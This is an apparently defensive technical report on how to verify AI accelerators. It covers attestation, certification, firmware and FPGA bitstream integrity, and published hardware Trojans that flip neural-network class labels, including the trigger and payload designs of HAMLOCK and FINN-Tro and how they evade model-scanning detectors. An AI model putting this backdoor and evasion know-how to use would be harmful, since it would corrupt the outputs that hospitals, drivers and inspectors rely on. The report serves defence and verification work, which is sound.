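The GPU's report doesn't identify the model either, because the weights are data loaded later. To include them, the operator can have software in the confidential virtual machine hash the weight file and add the hash to the evidence. The verifier compares that hash with the hash of the declared model. This works only if the verifier has also checked the hashing program, and if that program runs only the file it hashed. Even then, a hidden circuit can change the weights on their way into the multipliers.

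Encryption can also tie a model to a machine. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key for a model's weights and releases it only after the machine has passed attestation. This reassures the model's owner that the weights went only to an approved environment. It is weaker evidence for a customer who wants to know which model produced an answer, since the same environment might also hold a cheaper model that needs no key.

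Attestation is also limited by its timing, since Nvidia describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, explains that the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. A pass should therefore remain valid for the firmware until then, but it doesn't cover everything that happens while the machine is working. Gu and colleagues found that some of the information accompanying commands between the processor and the H100 was unencrypted. Someone in control of the host could change it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The contents of the commands stayed protected, and the researchers reported the problem to Nvidia.

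The researchers also scanned the roughly 4.2 million register positions through which a host can query the GPU. With confidential computing on, 1,042 of them still returned a value. Nvidia hasn't published what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether these are harmless. The result shows how much of the "expected state" in a successful report the verifier takes on trust, though it isn't evidence of a security hole.

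*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out that many rented accelerators give an ordinary tenant no way to request an attestation report. A customer who will need attestation should require it in the rental contract.

### Key extraction and physical attacks

Attestation assumes that the private key has stayed in the chip. The main objection is that an owner with enough laboratory equipment might extract the key and then answer challenges without the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* makes this argument and proposes identifying chips by manufacturing variation instead. It cites laboratory work on other hardware, which makes the attack plausible, but it doesn't report extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU.

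Nvidia doesn't claim to prevent it. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service as outside the scope of the design. Software attacks, attempts to restore old vulnerable firmware, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks" are in scope. Their example of a basic physical attack is placing a device on the connections between components to read the data passing through.

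Gu and colleagues class opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or memory as a sophisticated attack, technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. The risk of destroying chips is a real deterrent to a data-centre employee with a grudge, but less of one to a government. At the roughly $23,000 per GPU in Hsu's order, ruining fifty chips to obtain one key would cost a little over a million dollars.

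Every chip has its own key, so stealing one wouldn't expose the others. But a stolen identity, like a copied serial number, can be detected only if it appears twice, and Nvidia can't revoke a certificate if it doesn't know about the theft.

Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that in 2025 researchers revealed physical attacks that undermine the confidential computing products of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work didn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave a similar answer to a separate report from researchers in Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham.

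AMD has since fixed a different problem that also requires physical access. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin it published in August 2026, lists firmware updates for several generations of its EPYC server processors, released between November 2025 and April 2026. AMD describes the updates as an extra layer of defence against an attack that its design doesn't promise to stop. They don't fix the 2025 attacks, but they show that a vendor may still address an attack it considers "out of scope". A verifier should require the updated versions.

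These replies concern processors, but they matter for GPUs because Nvidia's system depends on an Intel or AMD processor. If an attacker breaks that processor's protection, the GPU may still produce a genuine report while the attacker controls the software around it. The vendors' promises also don't quite match. Nvidia's white paper lists devices on the processor's memory connections among the basic attacks its system should withstand, but Intel and AMD exclude the physical attacks that researchers reported to them, so a buyer should assume the narrower promise from Intel and AMD.

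How much these weaknesses matter depends on who the verifier suspects. A hospital that rents GPUs from a large cloud company mostly worries about mistakes, cost-cutting and network intruders, and attestation deals with those fairly well. An inspector enforcing an agreement against the chips' owner is in a much weaker position, since the owner has the chips, time to tamper with them and possibly a laboratory to do it in. The inspector therefore needs seals, cameras or repeated physical inspections as well as attestation.

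### Four things called certification

In a sales brochure, "certified" can mean that an individual chip's key has a device certificate, that a chip design has product certification (which usually involves an independent laboratory), or that an individual machine has a platform certificate (a signed list of its parts). The table includes platform certificates because buyers will see the same word used for them.

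| Scheme | What someone examines | How long the result holds | Does it cover the delivered unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The design documents and samples of one product version, against a written list of security claims | Normally five years | No |
| FIPS 140-3 | The design and samples of one cryptographic module, with listed hardware and firmware versions | Normally five years; two for an interim validation | No |
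| OCP S.A.F.E. | Mainly the source code of one firmware version | No fixed term; a new version needs a new review | Only its firmware, if the hash matches |
| Platform certificate | The manufacturer's parts list for one machine | Until someone changes a part or the certificate expires | Yes, but only which parts it contains |

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The manufacturer states what the product is supposed to resist, a licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national authority issues the certificate. The claims can be narrow, so the buyer should read them before the certificate. Most advertisements quote the evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory worked. The vulnerability analysis rating, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5, is more useful for judging resistance to key extraction. At level 5 the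 laboratory assumes a highly capable attacker. Smart-card chips often reach this level, and their evaluation includes physical attempts to extract the keys.

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt, sign and store keys. Of its four levels, level 1 requires almost no physical protection, level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, and levels 3 and 4 require progressively more. A level 1 certificate therefore does not show that a chip can resist attack in a laboratory. The module's boundary matters as much as the level. If it contains only the small security processor inside a GPU, the certificate does not cover the thousands of circuits that multiply weights. Buyers should also check the certificate's date, because those issued under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to leave the active list in September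 2026.

The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) concentrates on firmware. An approved review company examines the source code and publishes a short report with the problems it found and the hash of the version it reviewed. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the code. The review helps with a weakness of attestation, where a matching measurement shows that the firmware is Nvidia's, for example, but not that it is well written.

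A platform certificate is a list of a server's parts, signed by the manufacturer and tied to a security chip on the motherboard. The recipient later compares the list with the parts the machine reports. Boyens and colleagues' guide uses these certificates to check computers on delivery. When someone replaces a part, the manufacturer can issue an additional certificate, without which the recipient couldn't tell an honest repair from a fraudulent swap.

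It is harder to say which accelerators are certified now. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't cover certifications in their white paper, and a chip can support confidential computing without holding any. A buyer should treat an H100, a B200 or any competing chip as uncertified until the seller provides a certificate or report that appears in the relevant public register. The registers are the Common Criteria portal, the US government's list of validated cryptographic modules and the Open Compute Project's collection of reviews. The entry has to match the chip's exact hardware and firmware versions. The US programme also lists modules still under evaluation, which are not yet certified.

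### One altered chip from a certified design

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 chips of a certified design and someone alters one of them. If the laboratory picked three chips at random from the whole batch, it would have a 0.03% chance of picking the altered one. If 100 chips had been altered, the chance of picking at least one would be about 3% (1 − 0.99^3), and the laboratory would then have to notice the alteration.

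Real evaluations are less favourable than this. The manufacturer normally supplies the samples, often before most of the chips exist. A chip that someone alters a year later, in the factory or in a repair shop, can't have been among them. The certificate remains correct because it describes the design, which the altered chip no longer follows.

At the higher levels of Common Criteria, evaluators look beyond the samples and examine security at the development and production sites, as well as the procedures for delivering the product to customers. These checks should make tampering harder, which is a good reason to prefer a certified product, but a buyer can't use them to determine whether a particular chip was tampered with.

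If a S.A.F.E. report gives a hash for the reviewed firmware, a buyer can compare it with the hash in an individual chip's attestation. If the two match and the measurement is sound, the chip is running the firmware the reviewers read. A buyer can't check the circuits this way, because a chip can't calculate a hash of its own transistors, and any measurement an altered chip made of itself would rely on the altered hardware.

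A platform certificate can reveal that someone replaced a GPU after the server left the factory, especially if it lists the GPU's identity key, which the replacement wouldn't have. But if someone altered the chip at the foundry, the server's manufacturer installed the altered chip and listed it in the certificate as the original part.

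## Checking firmware, feature settings and FPGA designs

A chip with a valid key may still not work as its manufacturer intended, because its firmware and many of its settings can change after delivery. On an FPGA, the circuit can change too.

### What can change on a genuine chip

Firmware sets a card's clock speed, voltage, power limit and fan speed. It also supplies the model name shown on the host computer, so altered firmware can make a card show a false model name or run faster than the manufacturer allows. Extra speed matters if an agreement limits computing power. An operator who declares 2,400 GPUs and raises their clock speed by 10% gains the equivalent of up to 240 undeclared GPUs. A chip running beyond its limits can also make arithmetic errors, which may change an AI model's answers.

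Feature settings switch parts of a chip on or off. Some are software options, such as memory error correction. On some boards, small resistors set part of the identity that the chip reports. Manufacturers also burn fuses inside the chip, for example to disable faulty cores or close debugging connections.

A new bitstream can replace an FPGA's entire circuit, so a card that classifies X-rays one day can do something unrelated the next and still have the same serial number.

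| Where the change is | How long it lasts | What the inspector should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Permanently | Check them at any visit |
| Resistors on the board | Until someone resolders them | Compare the board with a genuine one |
| Firmware or bitstream in flash memory | Until someone rewrites it | Check without warning, since the operator can restore the approved file before a visit |
| Processor microcode update | Until restart | Record it before switching the machine off |
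| Circuit loaded into a typical FPGA | Until power is lost or a new design is loaded | Check the running circuit as well as the stored file |

Microcode is the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. The original version is permanent, but Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* explains that an update lasts only for one session. Restarting a machine can therefore erase the evidence of a malicious update, so it is best to take readings both before and after a restart.

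### Signed firmware at start-up

The first defence is to make the chip run only approved firmware. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the chip checks the signature before running the firmware. The chip holds the matching public key, or a hash of it, in permanent memory or fuses. The manufacturer therefore decides which firmware is approved, and the inspector doesn't need a reference file for this step.

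*Achilles Heel in Secure Boot* (Ravi, Jati and Bhasin, 2024) describes how secure boot works on the Zynq-7000, a Xilinx chip that combines a processor with an FPGA. Code in permanent memory checks a program called the boot loader, which then checks the bitstream and the software before loading them.

The boot loader's checking code had been faulty for more than ten years. It read a table of contents twice, verified the second copy and used the first, so it could accept unsigned software. The researchers reported this on 8 March 2022, and Xilinx published a corrected boot loader on 25 March. The researchers' demonstration required a small change to the boot loader that a real attacker couldn't easily make, but they thought specialised hardware could make the change unnecessary.

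They found no such mistake in the permanent code. This was fortunate, because Xilinx couldn't have corrected it with an update.

Nvidia's consumer cards have had a similar lock since the GeForce 900 series. A security processor on the chip stops the GPU from starting with unauthorised firmware. *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (btarunr, 2023) reported two tools that weakened this protection. On cards up to the RTX 20 series, owners could bypass the signature check and install edited firmware to raise power limits and change voltages.

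On newer cards, up to the RTX 4090, the tools bypassed only the check that the firmware was meant for that vendor's version of the card. Owners still had to use unedited, signed firmware, but could take it from a version with a higher power limit. The report mentions no fix from Nvidia, so an inspector shouldn't rely on the firmware lock on an RTX 20 or older card. These were consumer products, so the report is not evidence that an H100 has the same weakness.

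A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but the firmware may belong to another card, so the inspector also has to compare its hash with the reference for the exact card. A dealer might alter an old GTX 970's firmware to make it display the name RTX 4090, but this can't add memory or arithmetic circuits, so the memory and speed tests would still expose the card.

In the same discussion, an administrator of the site said that the signature check on AMD's 5000-series cards covered only some parts of the firmware.

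### The AMD microcode flaw

In February 2025 Google and AMD disclosed a flaw in the way AMD processors check microcode updates. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google team's explanation. A signature check first hashes the file, and it must be practically impossible to construct a different file with the same hash. AMD used a hash function that ensures this only if its key is secret. Every processor needed the key to check updates, and many generations shared the same key. The researchers recognised the key as an example from a US government publication, and could then make unauthorised updates that the processors accepted.

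Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) warns that a malicious update could stop the processor from executing instructions correctly. Such an update could also break the protection of confidential virtual machines, on which Nvidia's GPU attestation depends. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, which are hard for an outsider to get, but an operator already has them.

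Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists AMD's EPYC server processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. The flaw may also affect processor cores built into accelerators. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-36347* (2025), an automated listing, also lists the Instinct MI300A, an AMD accelerator with processor cores in the same package. An owner should confirm this with AMD.

AMD sent a fix to computer manufacturers in December 2024 and added Zen 5 to its bulletin in April 2025. The fix replaces the unsuitable function with a secure one. It also makes a separate security processor install the new check before the main cores can accept a microcode update. Ubuntu says a complete fix requires new start-up firmware (BIOS) from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update.

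AMD publishes the minimum safe version for each processor family, for example microcode 0x0A0011DB for the "Milan" EPYC processors. An inspector can read the installed version through the operating system. The processor's attestation report is better evidence, and AMD says a confidential virtual machine can use it to confirm the fix.

### Recorded measurements and protection against old versions

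The second defence is a signed attestation report that records what the chip loaded. The manufacturer normally publishes the reference values, but a verifier can save a copy and decide which versions to accept. This is useful if the verifier doesn't want the manufacturer to approve new firmware without notice.

Faulty measuring code may record an approved hash for altered firmware, and the signature on the report will still be valid. To detect the alteration, the verifier needs either corrected measuring code or a check that doesn't depend on that code.

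A correct measurement can also become misleading while the machine is running, because an attacker may be able to use a flaw in approved firmware to take control of it after the chip has recorded its hash. Disclosures in 2026 show this is a practical concern for AI hardware. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the system firmware of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer. A privileged attacker could write outside the permitted memory area, which might let them run their own code and tamper with data. INCIBE published the entry on 25 August with a severity score of 8.2 out of 10.

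NVIDIA credits Alex Matrosov with reporting this flaw and three others. One of those three could leak information, and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24225* lists DGX Spark firmware below version 1.110.13 as affected. In November 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council had already warned of a critical flaw that gave privileged users access to protected areas of the DGX Spark's main chip.

VPN Central's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM* (2026) reports a flaw in the microcontroller firmware of HGX and DGX B300 data-centre systems that could allow data tampering. It lists B300 1.4 as the fixed version, which an operator should check against Nvidia's own bulletin. None of these reports shows that anyone has changed a deployed model's answers, but they show why a verifier needs to remove vulnerable versions from the approved list, even when Nvidia signed them.

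The third defence is rollback protection. An old, vulnerable version keeps its valid signature, so a signature check alone will accept it. The chip can prevent this by storing a minimum version number in fuses or protected memory and refusing anything older. The manufacturer decides when to raise the number. According to Islam and colleagues, Nvidia designed the H100 to resist rollback attempts.

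If the code that compares version numbers is faulty, or the manufacturer forgets to raise the minimum version, the old firmware loads normally. A verifier can catch this by comparing the version in the attestation report with their own minimum, but only if the measuring code is sound. Raising a minimum stored in fuses is irreversible, so a manufacturer may hesitate until a new version has proved reliable.

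Old microcode is a reason to reject a machine's current state, but it is not always a sign of tampering. Ubuntu warns that some older systems may revert to the microcode in their BIOS when they try to load an update made after the AMD fix. AMD therefore provided a last compatible version, from October 2025, for machines with an outdated BIOS.

### Bitstream protection and Starbleed

FPGAs need a fourth defence because the bitstream usually sits in a separate memory chip on the board, and anyone who can rewrite that memory can try to load a different circuit. Manufacturers therefore offer encrypted and authenticated bitstreams. Encryption hides the design, and authentication is supposed to make the FPGA reject an altered file.

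On the Xilinx 7-series, one secret key ultimately protects both. The card's maker or owner stores the key in the FPGA, either in fuses or in battery-backed memory, which loses the key if its power is cut. Anyone with the key can create a bitstream the FPGA will accept. This works well if the card's maker keeps the key and wants to stop thieves from altering the design. If the operator has the key, the check shows an outside inspector only that the operator approved the design.

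Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) found in *The Unpatchable Silicon* that this protection was broken on the 7-series. Using an attack called Starbleed, they recovered an encrypted design and produced an altered one that the FPGA accepted as authentic. The chip's built-in checking logic acted on parts of the file before verifying them. It also took the key for the authenticity check from the encrypted file, so breaking the encryption broke the authentication too. For one mid-sized chip, recovering the design took less than four hours, so one night of unsupervised access could be enough.

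Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) lists Spartan, Artix, Kintex and Virtex as the affected 7-series families. The older Virtex-6 was also affected, although the researchers could only partially recover its designs. Xilinx confirmed the flaw within a day and said that fixing it would require changing the silicon. The newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips resisted the attack.

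Xilinx told Computer Business Review that the only proven method required close physical access, but Ender and colleagues argued that an attacker could do it remotely by taking over a networked controller connected to the FPGA's configuration port. Both statements can be true, since the researchers' experiments used equipment connected to the boards. Xilinx's answer isn't reassuring to someone inspecting the owner's cards, however, because the owner has physical access.

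Board designers can make the attack harder by obscuring the design or adding a circuit that erases the key when it detects certain attempts. The researchers consider these partial measures. If an affected card has spent time in untrusted hands, an inspector shouldn't assume a bitstream is authentic just because the card accepts it.

Moving to a newer chip avoids Starbleed, but the settings still need checking. The *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) from AMD, which now owns Xilinx, says that devices that use RSA signatures but don't require encryption could load arbitrary bitstreams without reporting an error. The remedy is to burn a fuse that makes the FPGA accept only encrypted bitstreams. AMD says the encryption key needs no special handling if the owner doesn't mind other people seeing the design. That advice suits an owner protecting their own card, but an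 inspector still has to know who has the key.

Laboratory attacks also remain possible. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that someone who takes apart a multi-die package can read the unencrypted design from the connections between the dies. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack that lowers the supply voltage. AMD believes this attack affects Kintex-7 and Artix-7 chips and is investigating other products, including its Alveo accelerator cards.

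### Reading back the circuit

An inspector can also check which circuit the FPGA currently contains by downloading its configuration through a debugging port, a process called readback. The inspector then compares the configuration with a golden reference, normally the approved bitstream from the card's designer. The inspector should keep their own copy of that reference, because an operator asked to supply it during the visit could provide one that matches the altered circuit.

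Readback can reveal changes made after start-up. Some FPGAs can replace part of their circuit while the rest keeps working, and a hash taken at start-up wouldn't cover the replacement.

Memory cells change as the circuit runs, so the inspector has to leave the parts of the configuration that hold temporary data out of the comparison. If the weights are in the FPGA's internal memory, they may be in the ignored parts and need a separate comparison.

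Readback also conflicts with encryption. Ender and colleagues explain that turning on bitstream encryption on the 7-series blocks readback through all the external ports, which then return only zeros. This prevents a thief from downloading the decrypted design. A port inside the FPGA can still read the configuration, but an inspector outside the chip can use it only through a circuit in the loaded design. A dishonest designer could build that circuit to return the expected data.

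The parties should therefore agree on a method before the designer builds the card. Leaving the bitstream unencrypted allows external readback but removes protection against copying and, on the 7-series, against altered files. If the bitstream is encrypted, the inspector has to examine and trust the internal readback circuit. A fault in the readback logic or the comparison program can produce a match for the wrong circuit. The inspector should test the program beforehand with a bitstream that contains a known, harmless change.

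### A matching hash on an FPGA inference card

Suppose a hospital buys an FPGA card that sorts chest X-rays into "healthy" and "needs review". The supplier describes the circuit in a hardware design language, and design tools turn that description into a bitstream of about 50 million bits. An assessor tests the bitstream, approves it and records its hash. When the card starts, it hashes the bitstream it loads and reports the hash.

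The two hashes match, and the chance that a different file would match by accident is about 1 in 2^256. If the measuring code is sound, the assessor can conclude that the card loaded the approved design. This rules out, for example, that a technician replaced the file during a repair. The match also covers the model's weights if the file contains them, as it can for a small model. Weights that the host sends later need their own hash.

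Now suppose the design tools were corrupted, as in an attack researchers demonstrated on FINN, a tool chain that turns trained models into FPGA designs. The tools add a hidden circuit that labels any scan with a certain rare pattern as "healthy". The assessor's test scans don't contain the pattern, so the card passes. The assessor then records the hash of a file that already contains the hidden circuit.

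If a bitstream was corrupted before it was signed and approved, every later check will still pass. The supplier's signature will be valid, and the hash at each start and any readback will match, because they are compared against the corrupted file.

The assessor can ask a second team to rebuild the bitstream from the source design on a separate computer. If the tools always give the same output for the same input and settings, a different hash would expose tampering on one of the computers. But if both teams use the same corrupted tools, they will get the same corrupted file and the hashes will match. A different tool chain avoids this problem, but it will normally produce a different bitstream even when nothing is wrong, so comparing the hashes won't help.

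The more demanding alternative is to reconstruct the circuit from the bitstream and compare it with the source design. Xilinx doesn't publish how the 7-series bitstream encodes the circuit, but Ender and colleagues cite several research projects that have worked out ways to document it. They say this knowledge can be used to find Trojans and verify the output of the vendor's tools. For a large accelerator, the comparison takes a lot of specialist work, and the assessor still needs a source design free of malicious circuits.

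## How hidden circuits falsify a model's output

The X-ray card in the previous section passed every check on its bitstream because the hidden circuit was already in the file that the assessor approved. Researchers have published designs for such circuits since 2018. A verifier doesn't need to know how to build one, but should know where they can sit, who could insert them and how much they change a model's answers, because testing the wrong place won't reveal them.

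### Trigger and payload

The toy road-sign model in the first section gave a logit of 5 for "stop" and 4 for "right of way". Once a Trojan's trigger has fired, its payload could reverse that answer at several points. It could change a weight on its way into the multipliers, alter a value between two layers, or add 2 to the "right of way" logit at the end, raising it to 6. The stored model stays the same in each case. The software using the model receives "right of way" and can't distinguish it from an ordinary model error.

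The trigger determines how much control the attacker has. If the trigger is a pattern in the input, such as a sticker on a stop sign, the attacker can choose which sign a car misreads, but someone has to put the sticker there. A counter that fires after a set number of answers needs no sticker, but the attacker can't easily choose which input gets the false answer.

### A Trojan for one known model

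Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed what they believed was the first attack of this kind. They assume a chip with one trained model wired permanently into it, and an attacker somewhere in the supply chain, such as at the foundry. The attacker can read the model's structure and weights from the design but has no training or test data. In one of their examples, the attacker makes a diagnostic device misdiagnose selected patients to increase sales of a drug.

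The change affects a few neurons in one layer. Each neuron calculates one weighted sum and passes the result to the next layer. The attacker picks a single input picture in advance. The trigger detects the values this picture produces inside the model, and the payload shifts the results of the chosen neurons far enough to change the final answer.

Clements and Lao simulated the attack in software on two standard collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten categories). In the fifth layer of the MNIST model, they had to alter only 0.03% of the neurons on average, or about two out of 5,880, to get any wrong answer. To get a particular wrong answer, they had to alter 0.39%, or about 23. The model's predictions on the ordinary test pictures all stayed the same.

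In the last layer, altering one neuron out of ten was enough to produce a wrong answer. Some later designs exploit this by acting on the logits directly.

An attack that alters few neurons may still need a large circuit. Clements and Lao only sketch the hardware, and a trigger that has to detect one picture from the network's internal values might need a lot of logic. The attack also doesn't suit a chip that runs whatever model its owner loads, because an attacker at the factory wouldn't know the weights.

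### Replacing weights in a commercial accelerator

The Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built suits accelerators that can run many models, because the attacker loads the false weights after delivery. The attacker first has to copy the model from the machine to choose these weights. In a car, this could happen during a routine workshop inspection.

The researchers added the Trojan to Xilinx's Vitis AI accelerator and ran it on a ZCU104, an FPGA development board. The Trojan is in the part of the accelerator that fetches weights from memory, so a hash of the model file would still match.

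The trigger pattern covered 6.25% of the picture. With 30 weights replaced, the accelerator classified 78.15% of the marked stop signs as "right of way". Replacing more weights raised the rate to about 83%, where it levelled off. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed around 94%, the same as the clean model's after quantisation, which had already lowered it by three percentage points. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no delay.

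The accelerator is a commercial product and the team measured the effect on a real board, so this is good evidence that the method works on an FPGA. However, the researchers loaded the replacement weights by updating the bitstream, which is easier than loading them in an attack on a custom chip. A custom chip has no bitstream, so the attacker would have to build in a hidden way of loading the weights, which the researchers did not demonstrate. They argue that the attack carries over easily because Google's TPU has a similar structure, but they did not test it on one.

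The Trojan also works only if the right weights are in the right place. Warnecke and colleagues point out that shuffling the order in which weights reach the chip would stop the Trojan from working but wouldn't reveal that it was there.

### Splitting the attack between model and chip

Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) simplified the circuit in *HAMLOCK* by using the model to recognise the pattern. Their attacker works for a dishonest hardware manufacturer and can change both the chip and the model. The customer either downloads a pretrained model that the attacker has already altered, or trains a clean model and hands it to the manufacturer, which alters it while preparing it for the chip.

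The attacker adjusts the weights of at most three neurons to give unusually high values when a three-by-three-pixel square appears in the picture. Despite these values, the model itself still labels the picture correctly. On the chip, one small circuit checks a few bits of those neurons' results. If the values are high, a second circuit raises the logit of the attacker's chosen class above all the others.

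Neither the altered model nor the Trojan looks malicious alone. On clean hardware, the altered model assigned at most 0.6% of the marked pictures to the attacker's class. With the Trojan, the one-neuron version succeeded every time on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs, and ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes. The three-neuron version, which spreads the signal over several layers to make it harder to find, succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

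The researchers used design software to estimate the size and power of the circuits in a 45-nanometre process, but did not build a chip. The Trojan added at most 0.1% to the area. It added up to 3.4% to the power in one of the three accelerator designs and less than 0.05% in the other two.

Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that two programs for finding tampered models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, failed to detect the hardware backdoor HAMLOCK. This is weak evidence that HAMLOCK is hard to detect, because both programs also missed an ordinary software backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison. Two other detectors, which examine a model's internal values, caught more than 80% of the pictures that set off the ordinary backdoor but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK.

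But the researchers ran those two detectors on the model without the Trojan hardware, when it was still giving correct answers. The only detectors they tried on the complete system also performed poorly against the ordinary backdoor. The experiments therefore show that checking the model file is not enough, but they are only weak evidence that a good test of the whole system would fail.

### Adders that wear out early

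In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, Heidary and Joardar (2026) describe an attack that needs no extra circuit. They assume that a dishonest foundry or vendor of circuit blocks changes the wiring, and that an honest company tests the finished chips before selling them.

A multiplier consists largely of small adders, many of which add three bits at a time. The order of the bits doesn't affect the sum, since 1 + 1 + 0 equals 1 + 0 + 1. However, each input wire leads to different transistors, and certain transistors wear out faster the more often their input is 0. The attacker swaps input wires in selected adders to concentrate the wear on a few transistors, which gradually become slower. The chip allows a fixed time for each multiplication, so eventually some results arrive too late and the chip uses wrong bits.

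Designers already allow extra time for normal ageing, so the chip works properly at first. In Heidary and Joardar's simulation of a 22-nanometre process, accuracy stayed fairly constant in the early years and then declined. In one example, the attacker rewired only the adders on the multiplier's slowest path, and an image model's accuracy fell from 86% to 56% in four years. Rewiring every adder in an 8-bit multiplier reduced accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points across several kinds of model. The largest loss in the study was 64 points.

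One of these models, the small language model BERT, lost 15 points at judging whether sentences were positive or negative. The researchers expect a larger loss on harder language tasks.

The attacker can't choose which wrong answers the chip will give, so this method suits sabotage better than falsifying a particular class label. An owner would probably notice such a large loss of accuracy and replace the chip, but could easily blame the fault on age. Heidary and Joardar predicted the four-year results from ageing models rather than by manufacturing a rewired chip and wearing it out.

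### False class labels from corrupted design tools

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, September 2026) demonstrates a Trojan that changes class labels directly. The Trojan enters the design through FINN, the open-source tool chain used in the X-ray example.

FINN splits a quantised model into layers, selects a hardware version of each layer, and generates C++ code that describes the circuit. Xilinx's tools then convert the code into a bitstream. In the attack, corrupted tools tag the model's last layer when selecting its hardware version and add the Trojan when generating its code. The trained model and its weights stay the same.

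The attacker could be a dishonest member of the development team, or an outsider who has gained control of part of the software used to build the design. They don't need the training data or the trained model. The attack still requires privileged access, but that access is probably easier to get than access to a foundry, because the attacker only has to change software.

A FINN accelerator has a separate piece of hardware for each layer. The last layer calculates the logits and sends them to a block called Label Select, which outputs the class with the highest logit. The Trojan sits at the end of the last layer. It collects the logits, changes them if the trigger has fired, and passes them on. Label Select still works correctly, but when the trigger has fired, it compares false logits.

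Ahmed and colleagues give the example of swapping the logits of classes 3 and 7. Suppose that a model looks at a handwritten 3 and calculates these logits, with all other digits lower:

| Digit | Logit before the swap | Logit after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |

The Trojan's swap makes Label Select output 7 instead of 3. It wouldn't change the label of a picture of a 1 if the logit for 1 was the highest, because the swap doesn't move that logit. Only pictures that the model would have labelled 3 or 7 get a different label.

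The Trojan can swap two logits, add 255 to the logit of class 3 so that the model always outputs class 3, or subtract 255 from it so that the model practically never does. The trigger is a counter that activates the payload either for every fifth picture or permanently from the fifth onwards.

The researchers tested all six combinations on a PYNQ-Z1, an inexpensive development board with a Xilinx FPGA. They used a small MNIST model and a 12-layer CIFAR-10 model and ran 1,000 pictures at a time.

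| Payload | When it acts | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean design) | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise the class 3 logit | Every fifth picture | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise the class 3 logit | From the fifth picture on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two logits | Every fifth picture | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two logits | From the fifth picture on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
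| Lower the class 3 logit | Every fifth picture | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower the class 3 logit | From the fifth picture on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Simple arithmetic roughly accounts for these results. If the accelerator labels nearly everything as class 3, it is right only for the roughly one tenth of pictures that belong to that class. If it does this for one picture in five, the expected accuracy on MNIST is 0.8 × 92.96% + 0.2 × 10.12%, or about 76.4%, close to the measured 76.20%. A permanent swap makes the results wrong for two classes out of ten, and the MNIST model lost about 18 points.

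The mildest attack, which lowered the class 3 logit for every fifth CIFAR-10 picture, reduced accuracy by only 0.90 points, but a small loss can still be serious. Suppose the X-ray card receives 1,000 scans, of which 20 need review, and would normally label all of them correctly. A payload that suppresses the "needs review" label would make the card miss all 20, yet its accuracy would still be 98%. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rate of each class as well as the overall accuracy.

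Ahmed and colleagues report that the Trojan went undetected throughout the design process. FINN's check compares the design's output with a golden reference, but it runs one input at a time and resets the design before each run, so the counter never reaches five. This claim of non-detection doesn't cover the finished board. With this experiment's settings, a test with 1,000 labelled pictures would immediately reveal the worst attacks, as the researchers' own accuracy measurements did. They note that an attacker could choose a longer count.

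Because the trigger was a counter, the demonstration also didn't target chosen pictures. A circuit that labels only scans with a rare pattern as "healthy", as in the X-ray example, needs a trigger that depends on the input, which Ahmed and colleagues leave to future work.

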